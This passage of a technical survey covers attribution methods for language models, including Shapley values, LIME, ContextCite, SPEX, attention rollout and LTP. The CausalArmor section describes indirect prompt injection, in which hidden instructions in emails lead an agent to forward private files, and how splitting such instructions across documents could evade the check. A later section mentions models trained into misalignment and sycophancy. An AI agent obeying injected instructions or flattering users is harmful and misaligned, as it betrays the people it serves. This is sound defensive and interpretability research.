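The two methods give "bad" scores of opposite sign. Leave-one-out is the better choice for an editor deciding whether to delete "bad" from this phrase, because it measures the effect of that deletion, which here would lower the score. The Shapley value is negative because it also counts the order in which "bad" is added first and stands alone. However, Shapley values satisfy completeness, with the empty text as the baseline, while leave-one-out scores generally don't.

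Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. They proved that only one explanation that assigns each feature a number and adds the numbers up has three properties. Local accuracy is their version of completeness. Missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, the feature's score does not fall. As with integrated gradients, the theorem establishes which scores to use if users want these properties, but not whether an average over all orders is what they want to know.

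The Shapley values in the table equal the integrated gradients scores for the same examples. To see why, suppose each word arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If "bad" arrives at time $\alpha$, "not" is already there with probability $\alpha$, so the expected effect of "bad" is $-2 + 3.5\alpha$. This equals the derivative that integrated gradients uses at the point $\alpha$ on its path, and both methods average it over all values of $\alpha$. The argument extends to any number of words, as long as the target for a half-present word is the average of the target's values with and without that word. The formulas for the two examples have this property because they are linear in each word.

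A neural network's output halfway between a zero vector and the embedding of "bad" need not be near the average of its outputs at the two ends. Replacing $3.5\,nb$ with $3.5\,n^2b$ in Example A changed the integrated gradients scores, but it doesn't change the Shapley values, which depend only on the four cases in the original table. In practice the two methods often use different end points as well, because ablation usually deletes or masks words, while integrated gradients starts from zero vectors.

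The main objection to Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. An exact calculation needs the target for every subset of units, which takes about a million model runs for 20 units and about $3 \times 10^{29}$ for 98. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* notes that the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method for the general case probably doesn't exist.

### Surrogate models: LIME and Kernel SHAP

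A cheaper approach is to run the model on a sample of partly ablated texts and fit a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known version, LIME, which can explain any classifier. For each altered text, let $z_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. LIME looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

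$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Big(v(z) - b - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2 + \lambda R(w),$$

where $\pi$ gives more importance to texts close to the original and the penalty $R$ keeps most of the weights at or near zero. The weights $w_i$ are the attribution. Because the sample is random, a second run can give different weights, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this and other sources of uncertainty in LIME.

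Fitting a linear model to all four cases of Example A, with equal importance and no penalty, gives weights of 1.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad". These are the Shapley values again, but the fit is poor. The surrogate predicts 0.125 for "not bad", whose real score is 1, and it is off by 0.875 in the other three cases too. It accounts for only about 35 per cent of the variation in the target, compared with 67 per cent for Example B. Testing a surrogate on new ablations is therefore a useful check. If it cannot predict the output, the units interact and one score per unit leaves out something important.

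For more than two units, equal importance no longer gives Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee found the weighting that does, and called the resulting method Kernel SHAP:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of units present. With ten units, a text that keeps just one of them counts 70 times as much as a text that keeps five. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty text, which forces the surrogate to match both exactly. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the approximation also assumes that features are independent and the model is linear, and neither assumption suits language well.

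### ContextCite

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) adapted surrogate models to identify which parts of a supplied text led a language model to make a statement. They distinguish this from finding passages that support the statement, which most citation systems try to do. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, the misread sentence caused the statement even though no passage supports it.

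The method first splits the context into sources, usually sentences. It then draws random masks in which each sentence has an even chance of staying, deletes the other sentences, and computes the probability $p$ that the model would give its original response. The response stays the same throughout, so each mask costs one run of the model and no new text. Next comes a change of scale, from $p$ to

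$$\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1 while a linear model's predictions can. Statisticians call this quantity a logit as well, although it is different from the score a language model gives each token. The last step is LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.

The penalty is why the method needs few masks. In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 masks. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 results. But only two sentences mattered much for this response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. In theory, when a response depends on $k$ of $n$ sources, this kind of regression needs roughly $k \log n$ masks, so adding irrelevant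 sentences increases the number only slightly.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions about Wikipedia articles and one of news stories to summarise. They measured how far the response's log-probability fell after they removed the one, three or five top-scoring sentences. They also applied random masks, added up the scores of the sentences each mask kept, and checked whether these sums ranked the masks in the same order as the response's actual probability. Fitted on 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, the gradient norm and a measure of similarity in meaning. Attention weights came close with Llama but did badly with Phi. Both measures test how well a method predicts the effects of removals, and ContextCite is fitted to predict those effects, so the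 comparison is biased towards it over gradients if removals are a doubtful test.

With the same number of masks, weighting them equally, as ContextCite does, found more influential sentences than using Kernel SHAP's weights, especially when masks were few. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored words instead of sentences, the predictions for random masks became less accurate. They suggest this is because a statement depends on a larger number of words than of sentences, and because words depend more on one another.

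Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information. For example, suppose ten documents each contain the answer, and the target is 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each document 0, and its Shapley value is 0.1. In a linear model fitted to equally weighted random masks, a document's weight is the probability that the other nine are all missing, which is 1 in 512. LASSO would probably set that to zero. They advise users to hold out a few masks and check the surrogate's predictions on them, but the check would pass here because random masks would almost never remove all ten documents.

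Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of those that remain. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the model's own previous sentence, so the passage that gave the birth year may score near zero for the age. A low score can also mean that the model learned the fact in training and didn't need the document.

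### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Leave-one-out runs the model once on the full text and once with each of the $n$ units removed. For a long document and a large model, this can take far more computation than generating the answer. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts to reduce it.

Texts that differ only in a missing sentence are identical up to that sentence, so the program can store the model's calculations for the shared beginning and reuse them. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it was 1.6 times faster. A second shortcut removes whole paragraphs first, keeps only those with the largest effects, and then removes single sentences from the shortened text. This works if a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. The correlation between that sum and the paragraph's effect was 0.97 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that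 require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

Replacing the model with a smaller one reduces computation the most. Liu and colleagues took responses by Llama 3.1 70B and measured how removals changed their probability under smaller models from the same family. The resulting scores had a correlation with the large model's scores of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter substitute and 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter one. One can also use the small model only to discard unimportant sentences and run the large model on the rest. Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, which is about 30 times faster than generating the response. With the same amount of compute, they also came closer to the exact leave-one-out scores than gradients, attention weights or ContextCite did.

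That comparison takes leave-one-out as the correct answer, so AttriBoT reproduces leave-one-out's errors. If two sentences in a paragraph state the same fact, removing the paragraph shows that it mattered, but the second stage then gives both sentences a score of zero. Substituting a small model for a large one works well when both rely on the same passages, as they seem to for these questions, but the large model might use a clue that the small one cannot.

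Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the text at all. They give each unit a dial $w_i$ that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (removed) and reduces the attention that the rest of the model can pay to it. If $\varphi$ is the target as a function of the dials, the result of removing unit $i$ has a Taylor series around the full text:

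$$\varphi(e_i) = \varphi(0) + \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial w_i} + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 \varphi}{\partial w_i^2} + \cdots,$$

where $e_i$ turns the dial for unit $i$ to 1 and leaves the others at 0, and the derivatives are those at the full text. One backward pass gives the first derivatives for all units. The higher terms would take too long to compute separately, so the method differentiates the gradient along random directions, and each direction provides a noisy estimate for every unit at the same time. It averages these estimates after discarding the extremes, and then measures directly the few removals for which the estimated error is largest.

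To estimate every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, the method needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ runs, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method with access to the same kinds of derivatives can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires stability, meaning that the terms of the series shrink quickly enough. In a small experiment, they gave Llama 3.2 1B twelve short news items, one of which contained the answer to a question about a ceramic coating. The first four terms did shrink, but, as they acknowledge, removing twelve items one by one may be faster. Each run also takes more computation than an ordinary one and requires the model's weights, so the method loses one of the main practical advantages of ablation. Its first correction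 is a gradient with respect to a word's presence instead of its embedding. This gradient is a first estimate of the effect of removing the word, and the later terms refine that estimate.

### Scoring combinations

The other way to handle interactions is to report them. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give one score per word assign positive scores to "never" and "fails" separately, although the praise comes from the two together. Earlier methods could score pairs or larger groups, but they had to list every possible group, which limited them to about 20 units. A text of 1,000 words has more than 8 trillion groups of five.

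SPEX writes the target as a Fourier series over sets of words. Let $s_i$ be 1 if word $i$ is present and −1 if it is masked. Any target can then be written as

$$v(s) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} F(T) \prod_{i \in T} s_i,$$

with one coefficient $F(T)$ for each set of words $T$. (Kang and colleagues use the opposite sign for present and masked words, which makes no real difference.) For "not bad" the series is

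$$v = -0.375 + 0.625\,s_{\text{not}} - 0.125\,s_{\text{bad}} + 0.875\,s_{\text{not}}\,s_{\text{bad}}.$$

The pair has the largest coefficient, 0.875, which equals the linear surrogate's error in all four cases. The error arises because a linear surrogate keeps only the constant and the terms for single words.

A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ coefficients, but for language models nearly all of them seem to be close to zero, and the large ones mostly involve fewer than five words. A representation with few nonzero coefficients is called sparse. SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients add up in groups, many of which then contain only one large coefficient. To identify the set of words that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with certain words switched between present and masked. The coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words, so the pattern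 of signs over many switches identifies the set. Kang and colleagues take the switches from an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over noisy channels, so SPEX can identify the set even if some signs are wrong. With their settings, the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the text's length, from roughly 25,000 for 100 words to 38,000 for 1,000.

The SPEX paper tests its method on film reviews with a small sentiment classifier, and on two question-answering datasets with Llama 3.2 3B. For long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the models' outputs on random masks up to 20 per cent better than methods that give each unit one score. The paper calls this measure faithfulness, but it covers only the models' behaviour on masked text. The paper also reports that the groups SPEX finds in HotpotQA overlap with the sentences people marked as evidence, which measures agreement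 with human judgement rather than faithfulness.

Scoring words as a group can reveal more than scoring them individually, as one of their case studies shows. They asked GPT-4o mini about a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar problem instead of the altered version.

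Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number about tenfold by using the fact that when a large group of words matters, its smaller subsets usually matter too. In two tasks, when one word was dropped from an important group, the remaining set was also among the most important more than 80 per cent of the time. Decision trees suit this pattern because they split on one word and then on another given the first. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, fits a sum of many small trees to the results and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. On average, ProxySPEX reconstructed outputs 15 to 25 per cent better than LASSO, whose accuracy stopped improving as the number of masks grew. With the same limited number of masks, SPEX often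 did worse than LASSO.

| Method | Approximate runs for 100 units | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 | The effect of removing each unit from the full text |
| Exact Shapley values | $10^{30}$ | Each unit's average effect over all orders |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in tests | Each unit's average effect over random masks |
| ProxySPEX | 2,000 | Units and groups of units |
| SPEX | 20,000 | Units and groups of units |

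Kang and colleagues concede that people may find long lists of interactions slow to read. A score for every important group of words describes the model better than one score per word, but readers lose the heat map that made attribution attractive.

### When the model returns only text

Most of these methods need the probability of a response, but some online services return only the response itself. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, which can work from the responses alone. The model writes a new response to each altered input, and a function called a scalarizer scores how the new response compares with the original. The score can be the similarity between their embeddings, or a second model's estimate of whether the original response implies the new one.

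In their example, the model uses a short biography of Beyoncé to answer where she was born. Its original answer, "She was born and raised in Houston", scores 1. If the words "and raised" are removed from the biography, the answer becomes "She was born in Houston" and scores 0.4. If the whole passage about Houston is removed, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, which scores 0.01.

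To limit the number of runs, MExGen starts with large units such as paragraphs or sentences and divides only the most important ones into phrases and words. It can score these units by leave-one-out, by a local version of Shapley values, or by C-LIME, a variant of LIME that removes only a few units at a time. C-LIME uses 5 or 10 runs per unit, while LIME defaults to thousands of runs regardless of the text's length. On summaries and question answering, some of the text-only scalarizers gave explanations close to those based on log-probabilities. MExGen also identified passages with larger effects on the output than those that language models, including DeepSeek-V3, named when prompted to explain their outputs.

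Nguyen's objection to letting a model write a new response applies here, because the scores then measure how the answer would change rather than what supported the original. The scores also depend on the scalarizer. A scalarizer that treats "born in Houston" and "born and raised in Houston" as equivalent would give "and raised" no credit.

### A check on AI agents

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses leave-one-out to protect AI agents from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the web pages or emails an agent reads, such as an order to forward private files. Many defences clean or check everything the agent reads, which is slow and can remove information the agent needs. CausalArmor runs only when the agent proposes an action that could do harm, such as sending a message or writing a file, and measures what led to that action.

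Let $Y$ be the proposed action and $C$ everything in the agent's context. The influence of a piece of context $X$ is the leave-one-out score divided by the number of tokens in the action:

$$\Delta_X = \frac{1}{|Y|}\Big[\log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)\Big].$$

CausalArmor computes this for the user's request $U$ and for each result $S$ the agent received from an outside source. It flags $S$ if $\Delta_S > \Delta_U - \tau$. With the default $\tau = 0$, it flags outside text that did more to produce the action than the user's request did. A language model then removes instructions from the flagged text but keeps the facts. The program blanks out the agent's reasoning from that point on, and the agent chooses again. Since commercial services often don't reveal the necessary probabilities, a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, computes the scores.

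On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 injection tasks for agents that handle banking, travel and office work, attacks almost never succeeded against CausalArmor, and agents completed harmless tasks nearly as quickly and as well as with no defence. DoomArena is harder because the attacker is a language model that follows the conversation and adapts. In its retail setting, with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, 89 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence and 3.7 per cent with CausalArmor. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 74 to 71 per cent, and response time rose by 38 per cent. PiGuard, a classifier trained to detect suspicious text, let 5.6 per cent of attacks succeed but reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 55 per cent.

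Leave-one-out suits this application because the program only needs to know whether the action would have been likely without this text, and a false alarm does little harm. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the account number and the amount have to come from the invoice, so outside text may well dominate a legitimate payment. The program then cleans a harmless document, which delays the agent for some time.

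Redundancy is a more serious problem. Kim and colleagues warn that attackers may spread their influence over several pieces of text to lower each one's score. An attacker who hides the same instruction in two emails recreates Example B, since removing either email leaves the other to trigger the action. Both emails can then score close to zero. The user's request may also score close to zero, because the user never asked for the action. Whether the check catches the attack could then depend on small differences between the scores. A higher $\tau$ would flag both emails, but also more harmless text.

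## The case for following information inside the transformer

In a transformer, information can pass from one word's position to another's only through attention, and the model computes a weight for every such transfer. A third group of researchers think attributions should follow this routing, which gradient and ablation methods do not use. The weights require no extra computation, and they already look like an attribution, with one positive number per token and all the numbers summing to 1.

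Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from the running vector. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Queries and keys determine which positions the head draws on, and values determine what it takes from them.

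### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words are responsible for a prediction. They mostly used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

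Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order) was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.3 between attention and leave-one-out. On posts about baseball and hockey, both correlations were about 0.1. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. For each text, Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the alternative weights favoured "was", but the prediction was the same. The main exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words are decisive and moving weight away from them did change positive predictions. Serrano and Smith reached a similar conclusion in the same year by setting the largest weights to zero. They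 often had to remove many weights before the prediction changed, as *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) recounts.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. They pointed out that a trained part of the network computes the weights, so weights that someone else inserts for one text are not an explanation the network could have produced. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. Some of the datasets were unsuitable for testing the question because attention hardly affected performance on them. When all weights were forced to be equal, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on the two news datasets fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934.

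For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to match the first one's predictions on every text while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews, it matched the first network's accuracy with clearly different weights, though the difference was less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's search. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes every word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this simpler network had an F1 score of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the first network's weights and 0.503 with the second's. The first network's weights also gave better results on the two sentiment datasets, but on a task about anaemia the second's were just as good.

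Trained attention weights therefore pick out words that are useful for the task. This doesn't show that the weights are faithful, because the network may not have relied on a useful word for a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warn against treating the weights as the only true explanation. People can't be expected to notice the difference, either. *Learning to Deceive* trained models to keep their attention away from a set of forbidden words, and people still found the resulting attention maps believable.

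When Jain and Wallace replaced their recurrent network with one in which each word's vector depended on that word alone, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. In a recurrent network, the vector at the position of "waste" also contains information about its neighbours, so the attention weight on that position doesn't measure attention to "waste" alone. A transformer mixes information between positions at every layer, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, each with its own weights. Any method that starts from attention has to trace this mixing or find out which heads to trust.

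### Attention rollout and value zeroing

Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema's attention rollout (2020) traces the mixing by multiplying the layers together. For each layer $l$, it averages the heads' weights into one matrix $A^{(l)}$. Because the block adds its output to a running vector that also keeps its old content, rollout gives half the credit to the position itself:

$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \tilde{A}^{(L)}\,\tilde{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(1)}.$$

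Row $i$ of $R$ contains the scores of all tokens for position $i$. Computing $R$ requires one run of the model with the attention weights saved, without gradients or ablation.

Suppose a decoder-only model processes "not bad", and at every layer "bad" gives weight 0.6 to "not" and 0.4 to itself. "Not" comes first, so it can only attend to itself. After the adjustment, "bad" passes 0.3 of its credit to "not" at each layer and keeps 0.7. "Not" therefore has 0.51 of the credit after two layers and 0.986 after twelve. Credit can only move towards the start of the text, so in a deep model the earliest tokens get nearly all of it. Rollout also gives the same scores whether the output being explained is "barking" or "walking". It ignores the value vectors too, so a position with a large attention weight gets credit even if it adds almost nothing to the head's output.

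Value zeroing, which Hosein Mohebbi and colleagues introduced in 2023, fixes the last of these problems with a small ablation inside each layer. It sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero, leaves the attention weights as they are, and recomputes the layer's output at position $i$. The score is the change in direction of that output:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\!\big(\tilde{x}_i,\ \tilde{x}_i^{\,\neg j}\big),$$

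where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the normal output and $\tilde{x}_i^{\,\neg j}$ the output without $j$'s value. The recomputation includes the feedforward block, which rollout leaves out. Zeroing every token in every layer costs roughly as much as one extra run per token, about the same as leave-one-out, and it requires access to the model's internals. To get from single layers to the whole model, one multiplies the matrices as in rollout, so the scores still have no target.

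### Relevance propagation

AttnLRP, by Reduan Achtibat and colleagues (2024), does start from a target. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from image classification that treats the chosen logit as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it back through the network. If a unit $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$ has relevance $R_j$, each input receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

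$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

If a unit has a value of 2 and a relevance of 2, and its two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to that value, the inputs receive relevance of 3 and −1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which would give completeness at the input.

Attention complicates this because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the text. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), input times gradient gives each factor 1, which adds up to twice the output. AttnLRP gives each factor half. With $p$ for an entry of the output vector, the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ receives

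$$R(\alpha_{ij}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_p \frac{\alpha_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{o_{ip}}\,R(o_{ip}),$$

and the values receive the other half. To go back through the softmax, write $s_{ij}$ for the attention score $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$. Its relevance is

$$R(s_{ij}) = s_{ij}\Big(R(\alpha_{ij}) - \alpha_{ij}\sum_m R(\alpha_{im})\Big).$$

This second rule is ordinary input times gradient applied to the softmax, and it does not preserve the total. AttnLRP is therefore best understood as input times gradient with some of the backward steps replaced. It needs one forward pass and one backward pass, and someone has to write the rules for each type of layer. Defenders of gradients would object that, like DeepLIFT, it violates implementation invariance.

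### Learning which heads to trust

AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed as a successor to ContextCite, keeps the raw attention weights but learns how much to rely on each head. The score of a source $i$, such as a token or a sentence, is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\,a_{lh}(i),$$

where $a_{lh}(i)$ is the total attention that head $h$ of layer $l$ pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response. In one of their examples, a model states the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head puts high weights on the three field-goal distances in the match report, while two others put theirs on seemingly unrelated words.

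The coefficients $\theta_{lh}$ come from ablation. For each of 2,000 training texts, the researchers deleted a random half of the context 32 times, and then chose the coefficients whose predictions correlated best with the measured effects. This one-time training took about 64,000 runs of the model. Explaining a response afterwards takes less than half the time of a forward pass. Fitting a new surrogate on 32 masks for every response would take as many runs as the training after about 2,000 explanations.

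AT2 predicted the effects of ablations about as well as surrogates fitted to each text separately, including for Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average over heads did badly. Coefficients learned on general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned on the task itself. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the method to trace a reasoning model's final answers to sentences in its written reasoning. Because AT2 is trained on ablations, it defines influence as the effect of removing text. A head gets a high coefficient if its attention weights correlate with that effect, whether or not the information passed through that head.

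### Attention bias optimization

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, changed the attention weights instead of reading them. They put three contradictory passwords in a long prompt and asked the model for the password. By default it favoured the first. As they increased a bias added to the attention scores of the second password's tokens, the probability of that password rose from about 14 to about 40 per cent, and the model's answer switched.

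Their method, attention bias optimization, learns one bias $\beta_j$ for each input token, adds it to $s_{ij}$ in every head and layer, and minimises

$$-\log p_\beta(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_j \sigma(\beta_j).$$

The first term rewards biases that make the target token $y$ more likely. The second term uses the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to map each bias to a value between 0 and 1, and its penalty discourages large biases on irrelevant tokens. The learned biases are the scores. Using separate biases for each head made the optimization unstable and did not improve the results. In the long-prompt test that motivated the method, it put more of its total score on the relevant text than the methods it was compared with.

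The method uses gradients to fit the biases rather than as scores. This fitting takes many forward and backward passes for each explanation, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs. The formula also doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. Lowering every bias by the same amount doesn't affect the softmax but reduces the penalty, so unless something else limits the biases, their size depends on where the optimization starts and stops.

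Another concern is that attention bias optimization finds tokens that would support an output if the model attended to them more, which are not necessarily the tokens that produced it. A bias can have a large effect because the model had made little use of a word. Zhang and colleagues collected 50 mathematics problems that a model had got wrong by misreading a word, such as one where it overlooked "remaining" in "25% of the remaining". When they raised the attention to such words by hand, the model solved 45 of the 50.

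### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, return to a single backward pass. Every token in the vocabulary has a direction in which the model's last vector must move to raise that token's logit. Their method, LTP, starts from this direction, $t$, and sends it backwards through each layer $l$:

$$t_{\text{mid}} = t^{(l+1)} + g_{\text{ff}}\big(t^{(l+1)}\big), \qquad t^{(l)} = t_{\text{mid}} + g_{\text{att}}\big(t_{\text{mid}}\big).$$

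At the embedding layer, each token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the vector propagated back to its position, $S_i = x_i \cdot t_i^{(0)}$. If $g_{\text{ff}}$ and $g_{\text{att}}$ were the usual derivatives of the feedforward and attention blocks, $t^{(0)}_i$ would be the gradient and the method would be input times gradient. LTP alters both derivatives. It divides each block into paths that carry content, such as the values, and paths that control where or whether content flows, such as queries, keys and the feedforward gates, and gives each kind half the weight. For the gates, it replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, which is never zero. For the softmax, it uses AttnLRP's rule.

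Jantsch and colleagues tested the scores on Llama 3.1 8B by replacing token embeddings with zeros. A method does well if the probability of the correct next token falls quickly when the tokens it ranks highest are removed, and stays high when only those tokens are kept. The figures combine both results, and higher is better.

| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a paragraph | Film reviews |
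|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Input times gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

When the answer is in one place in a paragraph, averaging the raw attention weights works almost as well as LTP and better than integrated gradients. Rollout does much worse than the plain average, as expected if its credit drifts to the first tokens. LTP has its largest lead on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Jantsch and colleagues chose the equal weighting of content and control partly by comparing settings on the fact-completion data and other tasks. LTP's scores don't add up to the logit. On a normalised measure of the gap, where 0 means completeness, LTP averaged 0.73 and input times gradient 1.01.

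Computing an explanation takes one forward and one backward pass, but the program must store the activations of every layer, which uses a lot of memory for long texts. Unlike ablation, all six methods need access to the model's internals.

### From input tokens to internal components

The same formulas can score attention heads, neurons or other parts of the network. The standard way to measure a component's effect is activation patching, a form of ablation that replaces the component's activation with its value from a different text. For example, the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". In a second text, Mary gives the drink and the answer is "John". To measure one head's effect, researchers copy its activation from the second run into the first and measure how far the model's preference for "Mary" falls. Measuring every head in a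 model with a thousand heads takes a thousand such runs.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If component $H$ has activation $h(b)$ on the original text and $h(s)$ on the second, and $f$ is the target, the estimated effect is

$$\big(h(b) - h(s)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial H}\Big|_{b}.$$

This is input times gradient with $h(s)$ as the baseline, so it has the same weaknesses. If two heads do the same job, both can score zero, just as the words "brilliant" and "superb" can.

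Researchers can test a component by swapping in activations from a real run, which avoids the holes left by deleting words from a sentence. Jantsch and colleagues used this method to check LTP on 200 sentences of the Mary-and-John type, patching all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time. LTP's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured effects, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same in both rankings. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was close to arbitrary.

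At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, applied the estimate to latents. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. These directions, the latents, often correspond to recognisable concepts. For a latent with direction $d$, an activation $a$ with average $\bar{a}$ over many texts, and the gradient $g$ of the loss on a response, the score is

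$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big).$$

It estimates how much less likely the response would become if the latent returned to its average level. Measuring this directly for each of about two million latents would be far too slow.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health advice. They sampled 35 pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompts and selected the 100 latents whose scores differed most between the good and bad responses. They tested these latents by steering the model, which means adding or subtracting a latent's direction as it generates text, and had GPT-5 grade the results. On average, steering with the selected latents changed misalignment more than steering with the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. The same held for a model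 that validated users' beliefs too readily. A single latent linked to provocative language ranked first in both cases.

They also draw a distinction that applies to attention bias optimization. The gradient alone identifies latents that could produce a response, while the gradient multiplied by the activation identifies latents that were active and so may have produced it. Steering, which turns a latent up or down, tests whether it could produce the response.

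Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the scores by training. At each step, the program picks a random budget $k$ and gives every component $H$ a mask between 0 and 1:

$$m_H = \sigma(S_H + c_k), \qquad \sum_H m_H = k,$$

where $S_H$ is the component's score and the constant $c_k$ makes the masks add up to $k$. The component then takes the value $m_H h_H + (1 - m_H)\,h_H(s)$, a mixture of its own activation and the one from the second text. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer as well as possible at every budget. Components that survive a small budget also survive larger ones, like nested dolls.

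The method connects the main approaches. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient at the first training step is a form of input times gradient, and that the expected scores after one step are a weighted form of integrated gradients. Further training can move the scores away from both, towards values that best predict the effects of swaps. In September 2026 the method led the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures how much of the original preference remains when only the top components keep their activations, which is close to the method's training objective. Arora and colleagues point out that this measure favours large sets of components. On their own measure of small sets, integrated gradients was sometimes slightly better than the standard version of their method. The method also produces one ranking for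 a whole task, so it cannot explain a single output.

### Checking scores on latents against interventions

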